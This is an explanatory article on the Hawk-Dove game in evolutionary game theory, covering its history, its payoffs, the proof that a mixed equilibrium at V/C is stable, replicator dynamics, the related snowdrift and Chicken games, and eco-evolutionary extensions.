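# The Hawk-Dove game in well-mixed populations: why aggression persists at equilibrium

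## The Hawk-Dove game and the question behind it

The Hawk-Dove game is a model of conflict from evolutionary game theory, which treats inherited behaviours as strategies and measures their payoffs in offspring. Two animals of the same species compete for something, such as a territory or a mate, and each behaves as either a Hawk or a Dove. A Hawk escalates and fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. Political scientists study a game with the same structure under the name Chicken, and researchers on cooperation often call it the snowdrift game. The best-known result of the Hawk-Dove game applies to a population in which individuals meet at random and an injury costs more than the prize is worth. Natural selection then produces a lasting mixture of the two behaviours, in which the share of Hawk play equals the value of the prize divided by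 the cost of injury, although all would do better if nobody played Hawk.

### The puzzle of restrained fighting

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) pointed out in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that fights within a species are mostly less deadly than they could be. In many snake species the males wrestle and never use their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has long horns that point backward, and two males that want to fight have to kneel with their heads between their knees to point them forward. This is puzzling because a male that beats its rivals gains mates or territory and passes on more of its genes than they do, so one might expect selection to have produced the deadliest possible weapons and males that use them to the full.

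The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described fights between male cichlid fish that follow something close to a set of rules. The two males first display broadside, then beat with their tails, and finally grip and pull each other by the mouth. Sometimes one fish is ready for the last stage a few seconds early and lunges while its rival's side is still unprotected, but it stops before its teeth touch the skin. A reviewer in the London Review of Books retold the example but added that Lorenz had probably exaggerated how common such restraint is, and that Darwin's chapters on the "law of battle" are an unrelieved list of carnage. We therefore need to explain both why animals with dangerous weapons mostly fight by convention and why some still fight in earnest.

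Lorenz saw no difficulty in explaining why animals avoid maiming each other. In his view, animals behave for the good of the species, and a species is better off without such injuries. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) cited the biologist Julian Huxley for the usual statement of this idea. Huxley wrote in 1956 that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species".

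Natural selection does not favour a trait simply because it benefits the species. Suppose that all the males of a snake species wrestle, and that one is born with a tendency to bite. It wins its fights, fathers more young than the wrestlers do, and passes the tendency on. Biting spreads, even though the species may well be worse off for it. Only group selection could hold biters back for the good of the species. Groups with many biters would have to die out, or send out fewer colonists, fast enough to cancel the biters' advantage inside each group. Maynard Smith and Price judged that this works only in rather special circumstances and could not by itself explain such elaborate restraint, in anatomy as well as behaviour, in so many species, so restraint had to benefit the individual that showed it.

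Another possible explanation came from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who had stressed that a reckless fighter may injure close relatives, which carry many of the same genes. His explanation requires relatives to meet often, whereas Maynard Smith and Price's requires only that a behaviour's success depend on how common it is. For example, an animal that bites does well when its rivals only wrestle, but gets bitten when they bite too.

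### From a manuscript to a two-by-two table

John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, encountered the idea that restraint could benefit the individual in a manuscript that George Price, an American without formal training in biology, had sent to the journal *Nature*. According to Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Price explained how animals that retaliate when attacked could have an advantage. Maynard Smith saw merit in the argument but thought the paper was far too long for *Nature*, and suggested shortening it or submitting it to another journal. The manuscript later went missing, and *Birth of the first ESS* describes its rediscovery.

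Maynard Smith then spent three months in Chicago working out the formal theory. Its central idea was the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. In a 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith recalled inventing the Hawk-Dove game there too. This was during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were everyday words. Price, it turned out, had never published. The two agreed to write a joint article, which took about three years, partly because Price wanted more mathematics. In Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, Maynard Smith recalled that the model couldn't be solved on paper and that he had to learn programming to simulate it.

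The game in that 1973 article is much more complicated than the later standard version. Two animals alternate moves, and at each move an animal can fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. There are five strategies. Hawk always fights dangerously. Mouse, which Dove later replaced, never does, and it flees as soon as its opponent fights dangerously. Bully attacks but backs down if its opponent keeps hitting back. Retaliator fights conventionally until attacked, and Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally attacks to see what happens. In the simulation, Hawk was unstable and Retaliator was stable. This was the result Maynard Smith and Price wanted, because it showed that selection on individuals can produce limited war.

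The two-by-two game is a later simplification. Maynard Smith's 1974 article, which deals with contests decided by persistence alone, does not contain it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set it out in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, under the heading "'Hawks' and 'Doves'". It may have been printed earlier, since Maynard Smith wrote other essays on the subject in those years. The 1976 table has rows for "Escalate" and "Display" and uses D for the loss from injury. From here on, this loss is written as C, as it now is in teaching material such as Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

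### The payoffs

Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing an escalated fight. Each row lists the payoffs to the animal named at its left.

| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

It helps to put numbers in. Take V = 2 and C = 6.

- Two Hawks fight until one of them is hurt. They are equally good fighters, so each has an even chance of winning V and an even chance of paying C, which averages to (V − C)/2. With these numbers a Hawk gains 2 half of the time and loses 6 the other half, so the average is −2.
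- A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize without a fight, because the Dove leaves. It gets V, here 2.
- The Dove in that encounter gets 0. It goes without the prize, but it also goes without a wound.
- Two Doves display until one gives up. Each wins half of the time, so the average is V/2, here 1. Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that they settle the matter without much waste of time. If long displays are costly, this entry has to be lower.

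Payoffs are measured in reproductive success, or more exactly as the change in an animal's expected number of offspring that results from the contest. Every animal has some baseline of expected offspring from the rest of its life, and the contest adds to it or subtracts from it, so a payoff can be negative. A payoff of 0 means that the Dove keeps its baseline, not that it dies childless. When two birds dispute a territory, the loser usually settles somewhere worse, and V is the difference in expected offspring between the two places. For an item of food, as Maynard Smith explained, V is what the loser must spend to find another like it, which may be much less than the energy in the food.

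Measuring payoffs in offspring also removes an old difficulty. Game theory began as an analysis of human conflict, where money, injury and death have to be placed on a single numerical scale of preference, with no obvious way to do it. For animals the scale exists, at least in principle, because all such outcomes affect how many young an individual leaves. The animals don't need to reason, either. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, later summarised this as "natural selection replaces reason". A "strategy" here is only a rule of behaviour that offspring inherit.

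### What the game takes for granted

The table gives the result of one encounter, but how well a Hawk or a Dove does overall depends on whom it meets. The standard model's most consequential assumption is that the population is well-mixed, meaning that any two members are equally likely to meet. The share of Hawk play, x, is the fraction of contests in which a random member plays Hawk. In a large well-mixed population, every animal faces a Hawk with probability x, whatever it plays itself. If three animals in ten are Hawks, then Hawks and Doves both meet a Hawk in three contests out of ten. In a structured population, where animals meet only their neighbours, this chance can differ between Hawks and Doves, for example if Doves cluster together.

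Each contest is also one-shot, and opponents do not recognise each other, remember earlier fights or act on reputation. They have equal fighting ability, and no difference between them, such as size or which arrived first, can settle the contest in advance. The 1973 simulation had already assumed equal ability and no memory of earlier fights, but it let an animal respond to what its opponent did during the fight. In the two-by-two game, the only such response is the Dove's retreat.

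Hardly anyone takes these conditions as a description of real animals. Maynard Smith and Parker thought that most real contests are probably asymmetric, and Maynard Smith and Price noted that each animal can usually learn from a bout of harmless pushing how a serious fight would go. The simplified model is useful because any fighting or restraint in it must come from the payoffs and the frequencies alone.

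The outcome also depends on whether V is larger than C. If it is, a Hawk gets a positive payoff even against another Hawk, while a Dove gets nothing against a Hawk. Escalation is then the better choice against either opponent, and selection makes everyone a Hawk. In the standard case, C is greater than V. The best reply to a Dove is still to play Hawk, but the best reply to a Hawk is now to play Dove and walk away. Each behaviour therefore does well when it is rare, which keeps both in the population.

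### The same game under other names

Work on cooperation describes games of this kind with four letters. Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi (2009), in *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game*, treat Dove as the cooperating strategy and Hawk as the defecting one. T, the temptation, is what a defector gets from a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each of two cooperators, and P, the punishment, to each of two defectors. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a cooperator gets from a defector. In the Hawk-Dove game T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2, so when C exceeds V the order is

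T > R > S > P.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most familiar model of the problem of cooperation, has the payoff order T > R > P > S, which differs from the Hawk-Dove order only in the last two places. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) uses a version in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. A defector does better than a cooperator whether its partner cooperates (b against b − c) or defects (0 against −c), so cooperation disappears from a well-mixed population. In the Hawk-Dove game, being exploited is bad but mutual defection is worse, so some cooperation survives. The level of cooperation is the share of Dove play, 1 − x. If V exceeds C, however, the Hawk-Dove game has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

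The game of Chicken has the same payoff order as Hawk-Dove. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both may die. Tomassini and colleagues mention that people have analysed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in this way.

In the snowdrift game, a drift blocks the road between two drivers, and each can shovel or stay in the car. A clear road is worth b to each driver. Shovelling costs c, which they split if both shovel. This gives T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0, so the order is again T > R > S > P as long as b is greater than c. Doebeli and Hauert give the share of cooperators at equilibrium as 1 − c/(2b − c), so the share of defectors is c/(2b − c), which corresponds to V/C in the Hawk-Dove game.

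The match is exact. Adding (C − V)/2 to every payoff in the Hawk-Dove table gives 0 for Hawk against Hawk, (V + C)/2 for Hawk against Dove, (C − V)/2 for Dove against Hawk, and C/2 for Dove against Dove. These are the snowdrift payoffs with c = V and b = (V + C)/2, so 2b − c = C and the two ratios are equal. The cost of shovelling corresponds to the value of the prize because half of either quantity is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating.

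In the running example, adding 2 to each payoff gives a snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2. Dividing every payoff by 3 then sets the reward for mutual cooperation to 1.

| Encounter | Letter | Hawk-Dove | V = 2, C = 6 | Add 2 | Divide by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against Dove | T | V | 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| Dove against Dove | R | V/2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dove against Hawk | S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
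| Hawk against Hawk | P | (V − C)/2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column lists the values used in a later network study. In a well-mixed population, all three versions are the same game, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the difference between Hawk and Dove payoffs, and dividing by 3 shrinks every difference in the same proportion. The predicted share of Hawk play is one third in all three, whether calculated as V/C = 2/6 or as c/(2b − c) = 2/6.

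On a network this equivalence can fail. If individuals have different numbers of neighbours and add up their payoffs from each, one with ten neighbours collects the added constant ten times and one with two neighbours only twice. Tomassini and colleagues therefore use a corrected way of summing payoffs in their model.

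## Why a mix of hawks and doves is stable, and what it costs them

In a population where every other animal plays Dove, a single Hawk that arises by mutation meets only Doves, so it earns V in each contest. The Doves almost always meet each other and earn V/2. With the running value of V = 2, the Hawk gets 2 and a Dove usually gets 1. The Hawk leaves more young, which inherit its behaviour, so Hawks spread.

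A single Dove among Hawks gives way in every contest and earns 0. The Hawks fight each other and earn (V − C)/2 per contest on average, here −2. The Dove does better by 2 per contest, so Doves spread.

Neither behaviour can keep the other out, because the payoffs favour whichever type is currently rare. Game theorists call these anti-coordination payoffs, a term that *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (2025) uses in its study of hawks and doves that move around in space.

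### Where the two payoffs meet

Somewhere between the two extremes, both behaviours must earn the same. Let x be the share of Hawk play. An animal that plays Hawk gets into a fight with probability x and takes the prize unopposed with probability 1 − x. An animal that plays Dove gets nothing with probability x and V/2 on average otherwise. So

Hawk's payoff = x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V

Dove's payoff = (1 − x)V/2

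and subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

Hawk's payoff − Dove's payoff = (V − Cx)/2.

When there are no Hawks, this difference is V/2. It falls in a straight line as Hawks become more common, and when everyone is a Hawk it is (V − C)/2, which is negative if C exceeds V. It crosses zero at

x* = V/C.

In the running example, Hawk's payoff is 2 − 4x and Dove's is 1 − x. These are equal at x = 1/3, where both behaviours earn 2/3.

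The same argument works for any game with the payoff order T > R > S > P. Against a cooperator, a defector earns T − R more than a cooperator would. Against a defector, a cooperator earns S − P more than a defector would. The share of defectors at which the two advantages balance is

x* = (T − R)/(T − R + S − P).

In the Hawk-Dove game, T − R is V/2 and S − P is (C − V)/2. Their sum is C/2, so the ratio of T − R to the sum is again V/C. In the snowdrift game, the two differences are c/2 and b − c, so the ratio is c/(2b − c), as before. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) gives the share of cooperators in a large well-mixed population as (P − S)/(R − S − T + P), which adds up to 1 with the share of defectors.

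If C is smaller than V, Hawk always earns more than Dove, and everyone becomes a Hawk. Everyone also becomes a Hawk when C equals V, because Hawk earns more than Dove whenever any Doves are present. The two strategies tie only in a population made up entirely of Hawks, where both earn 0.

### The two conditions for evolutionary stability

Equal payoffs alone don't make a population stable. Suppose there is no rule about which side of the road to use, and half of drivers keep left and half keep right. Both habits are equally dangerous, but if slightly more than half keep left, keeping left becomes safer and everyone switches to it. To be stable, the mix of Hawks and Doves has to meet the stricter condition that defines an ESS.

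Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an animal that follows strategy I when its opponent follows J. Suppose nearly everyone follows I, and a small fraction ε follows some other strategy J. Under random meeting, the average payoffs are

(1 − ε)E(I, I) + εE(I, J) for the residents, and

(1 − ε)E(J, I) + εE(J, J) for the mutants.

Because ε is small, payoffs against residents matter far more than payoffs against mutants. Mutants playing J therefore lose ground to residents playing I if they do worse against residents than residents do, so that E(I, I) > E(J, I). If the two do equally well against residents, the rare meetings with mutants decide the outcome, and residents must do better in those, so that E(I, J) > E(J, J). Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these two conditions holds. Maynard Smith began his 1974 definition with the strict inequality against residents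 alone, then added the tie-breaking condition for cases such as this one.

The Hawk-Dove mix does depend on the tie-break. Consider an animal that plays Hawk with probability p against opponents that play Hawk with probability q. It gets Dove's payoff plus p times the difference worked out above:

E(p, q) = (1 − q)V/2 + p(V − Cq)/2.

If the opponents play x* = V/C, the last term is zero, so the payoff is the same for every p. A pure Hawk, a pure Dove and a mixer all earn 2/3 in the example. No mutant does worse against the residents than the residents do, and the test passes to the meetings with mutants. Let the mutants play Hawk with some other probability q. Then

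E(x*, q) − E(q, q) = (x* − q)(V − Cq)/2.

Because V equals Cx*, the second bracket is C(x* − q), and the whole expression becomes

E(x*, q) − E(q, q) = (C/2)(x* − q)².

This square is positive unless q equals x*, in which case the mutants play the same strategy as the residents. So x* is an ESS.

The formula holds for both pure mutants. Against a Hawk, a resident that plays Hawk a third of the time earns −2/3 and a mutant Hawk earns −2, a difference of 4/3, or 3 × (2/3)². Against a Dove, the resident earns 4/3 and a mutant Dove earns 1, a difference of 1/3, or 3 × (1/3)². Hawks lose more by meeting each other than Doves do, mainly because always playing Hawk is further from the resident's mix than always playing Dove.

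The residents' total advantage is ε times that difference, because only a fraction ε of their opponents are mutants. If pure Hawk mutants make up 1% of the population, they do worse than residents by about 0.013 per contest. Selection against rare mutants is therefore weak, and in a small population chance can easily outweigh it.

Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, generalised this proof to games with any number of strategies. They build a symmetric matrix from each game's payoffs and prove that a mix of all the strategies is an ESS exactly when this matrix is positive definite, which is the many-dimensional counterpart of a number being greater than zero. With two strategies, the matrix is a single number, and for the Hawk-Dove game that number is C, the cost of injury, which is what keeps the mix stable. With three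 or more strategies, a population near the mix can return to it even though the mix is not an ESS, as one of their examples shows. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, J. Haigh showed that some three-strategy games have no ESS at all.

### The path to one third

We can use the ESS test to show that a small disturbance dies out, but not to find how a population gets to V/C from far away or how long that takes. For that we need an equation of motion, such as the replicator equation, in which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average. Chen and colleagues credit the replicator equation to Taylor and Jonker, who proposed it in 1978, and to Schuster and Sigmund, who named it in 1983.

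The population's average payoff is x times Hawk's payoff plus 1 − x times Dove's. Subtracting it from Hawk's payoff leaves 1 − x times the difference between the two, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2.

The factor x appears because the number of young Hawks depends on the number of Hawks that produce them. The factor 1 − x appears because Hawks can gain share only when Doves lose it. The last factor sets the direction of change. If payoffs are counted per contest, one unit of time is the average interval between an animal's contests.

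The share of Hawks, x, stops changing at three points: x = 0, x = 1 and x = V/C. The first two are rest points only because inheritance cannot bring back a behaviour that no animal has. A few Hawks among Doves multiply at a rate of about V/2, and a few Doves among Hawks at a rate of about (C − V)/2, so the population leaves either of these points as soon as a single mutant of the other kind survives. From any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, the population moves to V/C, whether a fixed fraction of the animals always play Hawk or every animal plays Hawk a fixed fraction of the time. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) explains that the deterministic theory does not distinguish between these two cases.

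In the running example, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x), which can be solved exactly. The table shows two populations over time, one starting with 1% Hawks and the other with 90%.

| Hawk share | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average payoff | Time since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From below** | | | | |
| 1% | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 4.2 |
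| 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 6.6 |
| 33% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| **From above** | | | | |
| 90% | −1.60 | 0.10 | −1.43 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| 35% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 5.3 |
| 34% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 6.6 |

When Hawks make up 1% of the population, they earn almost twice as much as Doves, but their share grows slowly at first because there are so few of them. When Hawks make up 90%, their share falls about sixteen times faster than it grows at 1%, because a tenth of the population are already Doves and each Hawk is losing heavily. In both cases, the change slows as the share of Hawks approaches one third, where Hawks and Doves earn the same.

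Close to the equilibrium, the gap between x and V/C shrinks exponentially, at the rate

V(C − V)/(2C).

The rate of return to equilibrium is x*(1 − x*) times C/2, where C/2 is how steeply Hawk's advantage falls as Hawks become more common. In the example the rate is 2/3, so about half of any small gap closes in each unit of time. The return is slow when V is close to C, because there are hardly any Doves to reproduce. For a given prize, more severe injuries make the return faster, up to a limiting rate of V/2.

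### If nobody gains by keeping to the mix

At equilibrium, a Hawk, a Dove and an animal that mixes the two strategies all earn the same payoff, so a mutant does no worse against the residents than they do against each other. A University of Florida course page, *The Hawk-Dove Game*, considers whether the population might therefore drift away from equilibrium. It explains that the tie-breaking condition prevents this, because if the mutants became common, they would meet each other, and the residents would do better than the mutants.

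Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, raise a formal objection to the Hawk-Dove mix. Suppose an analyst reports a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, but the true population shares differ slightly from the reported ones, perhaps because of a measurement error. The equilibrium is "state-robust" if the reported behaviour is still a best reply at every state close enough to the reported one. The Hawk-Dove mix is not state-robust, because playing Dove is strictly better than playing the mix if the true share of Hawks is slightly above V/C, and playing Hawk is strictly better if it is slightly below. Since the mix is the game's only Nash equilibrium under random matching, the game has no state-robust equilibrium. More generally, Sun and Guo prove that when payoffs depend linearly on the shares, the only state-robust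 equilibria are those in which everyone strictly prefers a single strategy, apart from exceptional cases with built-in ties.

The calculation is right, but, as Sun and Guo say themselves, it answers a different question from evolutionary stability. They hold the prescribed behaviour fixed and ask whether an individual would still want to follow it. An evolving population isn't following a prescription. If it has too many Hawks, their number falls only because Dove is strictly better. Sun and Guo also prove that a mix can pass their test only if its strategies earn identical payoffs at all nearby states as well. In a Hawk-Dove population with that property, x would not tend to return to its old value after a disturbance, and the tie-breaking condition would fail. So no mix of two strategies can be both state-robust and evolutionarily stable.

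The objection does apply if someone uses V/C as advice. If an adviser slightly misjudged the population and told each animal to play Hawk a third of the time, a pure strategy would do better. The loss is small when the error is small. In the example, if the true share of Hawks is one percentage point above one third, an animal that plays the mix earns 0.01 less per contest than one that plays Dove.

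### A loss that selection does not remove

Every contest produces one winner, who gets V, so the two contestants gain V/2 each on average, whatever they play. The only waste comes from fights. Two Hawks meet with probability x², and each then pays C half of the time. The average payoff in the population is therefore

V/2 − Cx²/2.

The average payoff is highest when x = 0, meaning that there are no Hawks. In the example, a population of Doves would earn 1 per contest, but at equilibrium Hawks and Doves both earn 2/3. Doves earn less at equilibrium because a third of their opponents are Hawks, who chase them off. Doebeli and Hauert call such a game a social dilemma, since everyone at equilibrium is worse off than if all had cooperated by playing Dove.

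The table above shows that selection has no general tendency to raise the average payoff. The average rose from −1.43 to 0.67 in the population that started with 90% Hawks, but fell from 1.00 to 0.67 in the population that started with 1% Hawks. Selection drove that fall, because Hawks did better than Doves at every step.

To see why, follow what happens when one animal plays Hawk in a contest in which it would otherwise have played Dove.

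- Its own payoff changes by (V − Cx)/2, as before.
- Its opponent loses. An opponent that plays Dove would have had an even chance of the prize and now gets nothing, a loss of V/2. An opponent that plays Hawk would have taken the prize unopposed and is now in a fight, a loss of (V + C)/2. On average the opponent loses (V + Cx)/2.

The changes in the animal's own payoff and its opponent's payoff add up to −Cx, which is the rate at which the average payoff changes as x rises. But the replicator equation includes only the change in the animal's own payoff. When Hawks are very rare, an animal that switches from Dove to Hawk gains V/2 and its opponent loses V/2, so the switch only transfers half a prize. As Hawks become more common, the gain shrinks and the opponent's loss grows. At equilibrium the gain is zero and the opponent loses V, which is 2 in the example. Selection does not reduce x any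 further, because an animal that gives up playing Hawk at equilibrium benefits its opponents but gains nothing itself.

The loss doesn't help Doves spread, because it lowers the payoffs of both behaviours equally and only differences in payoff change the shares. It would matter if an all-Dove group outcompeted other groups, but Maynard Smith and Price thought such group selection too weak to rely on. Maynard Smith found the same conflict between individual and group in contests settled by persistence, in which the animal that displays longer wins. At the ESS, the contestants display for so long that their average gain is zero. The group would do best if each displayed only for a very short random period.

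### Costlier fights and richer prizes

At equilibrium x is V/C, so the probability that a contest turns into a fight is V²/C², and the average loss from injury is

V²/(2C)

per animal and contest. C is in the denominator, which means that more dangerous fights lead to less total damage. If C doubles, the share of Hawks halves and the number of fights falls to a quarter. Each fight is twice as costly, so the total loss halves. The average payoff is V/2 − V²/(2C). This equals V(C − V)/(2C), the same expression as the rate of return to equilibrium, which is why the number 2/3 came up for both.

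| V | C | Hawk share | Contests that become fights | Loss from injury | Average payoff | Average payoff if all were Doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 44% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 11% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 17% | 3% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 67% | 44% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 83% | 69% | 2.08 | 0.42 | 2.5 |

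The upper four rows may help explain why animals hold back in fights. Animals with the most dangerous weapons should fight in earnest least often, even if none of them acts for the good of the species. Chen and colleagues consider this an adequate explanation of conventional fighting, since most individuals play Dove when C is much larger than V. Some serious fights should still happen, because x* is above zero whenever the prize has any value.

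Damage is greatest when C equals V. Everyone then plays Hawk, and losses from injury cancel the entire gain from the prize. If C falls below V, everyone still plays Hawk, but injuries do less harm.

In the lower rows, the prize gets better while the danger stays the same. The loss from injury grows with the square of V, but the prize grows only in proportion to V, so the average payoff peaks when V is half of C and then declines. With C = 6, animals competing for a prize worth 4 do no better on average than those competing for a prize worth 2, and at V = 5 they do considerably worse. At V = 6 they gain nothing. Beyond that point the average payoff rises again, because everyone is already a Hawk and the number of fights can't increase.

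### Counting births and deaths separately

So far, V and C have both measured reproductive success. But a winner gains offspring, while a loser may be killed. The standard game subtracts C from V, which assumes that a birth and a death cancel out. This holds if the population grows without limit, or if crowding kills adult hawks and doves equally. It fails if crowding kills the young, because the value of a birth then depends on how full the habitat is, while the loss from a death does not.

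Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game*, analysed a version with a limited number of nest sites. Each newborn tries one site at random, and it survives only if the site is free. In the notation of a later paper, Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026), in *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, the winner of a contest produces F newborns, and the loser of a fight between Hawks dies with probability d. Let s be the fraction of sites that are free, which is also a newborn's chance of survival. Hawks and Doves then grow equally fast when

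x = sF/d.

This has the same form as V/C, with d as the cost and the prize discounted by s, the survival of the young. But s depends on the number of animals, which depends on how many die in fights, which depends on x.

Animals also breed and die for reasons that have nothing to do with contests, say at rates B and M. In the standard game such background rates make no difference, because they are the same for Hawks and Doves. Here they matter, because they change the number of free sites. The population has a constant size when surviving births equal deaths, or s(F/2 + B) = dx²/2 + M. Combining this with the previous equation gives two possible shares of Hawks:

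x = (1/2 + B/F) ± √((1/2 + B/F)² − 2M/d).

The lower share of Hawks is the stable mix. The higher one, if it is below 1, is a threshold above which Hawks take over completely. The 2026 paper labels the higher share as the stable one, but this seems to be a slip, since its own equations, like those of 2013, make the lower share stable.

With F = 1, d = 1, B = 0 and M = 0.08, everyone plays Hawk under the standard formula (V = C = 1), but the version with nest sites has a stable mix with 20% Hawks. The stable population occupies 80% of the sites, so a newborn survives with probability 0.2, and a prize of one newborn is worth only 0.2 of an adult. If Hawks exceed 80% of the population, they spread until they make up all of it. With these numbers the population then dies out, because births are at most 0.5 per animal per unit of time and deaths are 0.58.

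At the stable mix, Hawks reproduce and die faster than Doves. A Hawk produces 0.9 newborns per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.18, while a Dove produces 0.4 and dies at a rate of 0.08. Both produce five newborns per death, and because four out of five newborns die, each just replaces itself. This follows from a more general rule that Argasinski and Broom derived in *The nest site lottery* (2013). In a population of constant size, selection favours the strategy with the most newborns per adult death, because a single newborn takes over each site that a death leaves free.

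The shared loss from fighting is a smaller population, rather than fewer surviving offspring per animal. Without any Hawks, 84% of the nest sites would be occupied, compared with 80% in the stable mix. The average animal exactly replaces itself in both cases, because the population size stays constant.

If there are no background births or deaths, the formula gives only x = 0 and x = 1, whatever F and d are, and the mix disappears. Doves then never die, so they fill every site, no newborn finds a place, and there is nothing to gain by fighting. Argasinski and Broom point out that the textbook game implicitly assumes immortal Doves if its costs are read literally as deaths.

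Too many background deaths also destroy the mix. As M rises, more sites become free, prizes are worth more and the share of Hawks goes up, until the two values of x meet and vanish. With F = d = 1 and no background births, this happens at M = 0.125. In a simulation with M = 0.126, some populations slowed as though settling into a mix, stayed near it for a long time, then declined rapidly. When the 2026 model included seasonal changes in mortality, the shares of Hawks and Doves cycled instead of settling at a point, even though the seasons affected both behaviours alike.

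A contest can kill at once, while offspring take time to grow up. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026) adds this delay to the game. In its model, the value of a birth relative to a death depends on whether the population is growing or shrinking, so no fixed payoff table can describe the game. The effect of the delay depends on how crowding acts. When crowding killed adults, or killed the young at the end of their development, the simulated populations still settled down in the long run unless the seasons disturbed them. When it reduced the number of young at birth, one simulated population lost its stable state once the delay exceeded about 2.5 times the average interval between contests. Longer delays produced increasingly complex cycles and, at about 39 intervals, chaos.

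## Fixed types, mixing individuals and the effect of finite numbers

The Hawk-Dove equilibrium determines how often animals play Hawk overall, but not which animals play it. In the running example, with V = 2 and C = 6, a third of the animals could be lifelong Hawks and the rest lifelong Doves, or every animal could play Hawk at random in a third of its contests. The population could also combine fixed types with individuals that mix. For example, half of the animals might play Hawk in a third of their contests while a sixth are lifelong Hawks and a third lifelong Doves, or half might play Hawk in two thirds of their contests while the rest never play it. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a mixed ESS can mean either a genetically varied population or individuals whose behaviour varies.

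In all of these populations, one contest in nine turns into a fight and the average payoff is 2/3. To tell them apart, an observer has to follow individuals and check whether the same animals escalate every time.

### A line of rest points

Suppose a population has three inherited types: Hawks, Doves, and mixers that play Hawk with probability V/C. Let m be the share of mixers. In the running example, the population is at rest whenever there are twice as many Doves as Hawks, whatever m is. The rest points therefore form a line from a population of only Hawks and Doves (m = 0) to one of only mixers (m = 1).

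Under the replicator equation, an infinite population moves to some point on this line and stays there. The same holds with many different mixed strategies. *Evolutionary games* (2018) shows that every strategy present at the start remains indefinitely, because selection stops once the overall share of Hawk play reaches V/C.

Where the population ends up on the line depends on where it started. If h, d and m are the shares of Hawks, Doves and mixers, m³/(hd²) stays constant under selection in the running example. A population that starts with 60% Hawks, 20% Doves and 20% mixers ends up with about 24% Hawks, 49% Doves and 27% mixers. The mixers' share grows even though they never have the highest payoff.

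Mixers gain because they always do better than the average animal when the population is away from equilibrium. If Hawk play rises to 40%, Hawks earn 0.40, Doves 0.60 and mixers 0.533, while the population average is 0.520. If Hawk play falls to 27%, Hawks do best, but mixers again beat the average by 0.013. In general, this advantage is (C/2)(x − V/C)², where x is the frequency of Hawk play. The same squared term made the mix an ESS.

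### Does chance favour the mixers?

In a finite population, the share of Hawk play never stays exactly at V/C, because some animals leave more offspring than others by luck. Each disturbance gives the mixers a small advantage, so when selection returns Hawk play to V/C, the population has slightly more mixers than before. Repeated often enough, this should turn the whole population into mixers. Biologists call this the "trembling hand" argument, a name borrowed from game theory, where it refers to testing whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes by the players.

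Simulations did not show that finite populations always come to consist of individuals who all play the same mixed strategy. *Pure versus mixed strategists* (Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith, 1998) compared mixing individuals with combinations of fixed types that produce the same variety of behaviour, in a series of models ending with a Hawk-Dove game in a finite population. Mixers took over more often than chance alone would predict, but the probability stayed clearly below one however large the population was. *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* (Orzack and Hines, 2005) found that a finite population reaches the uniform mix much less often than earlier work had reported. Finite numbers have effects both for and against uniformity, and because these are of the same order in the population size, neither can be said to predominate.

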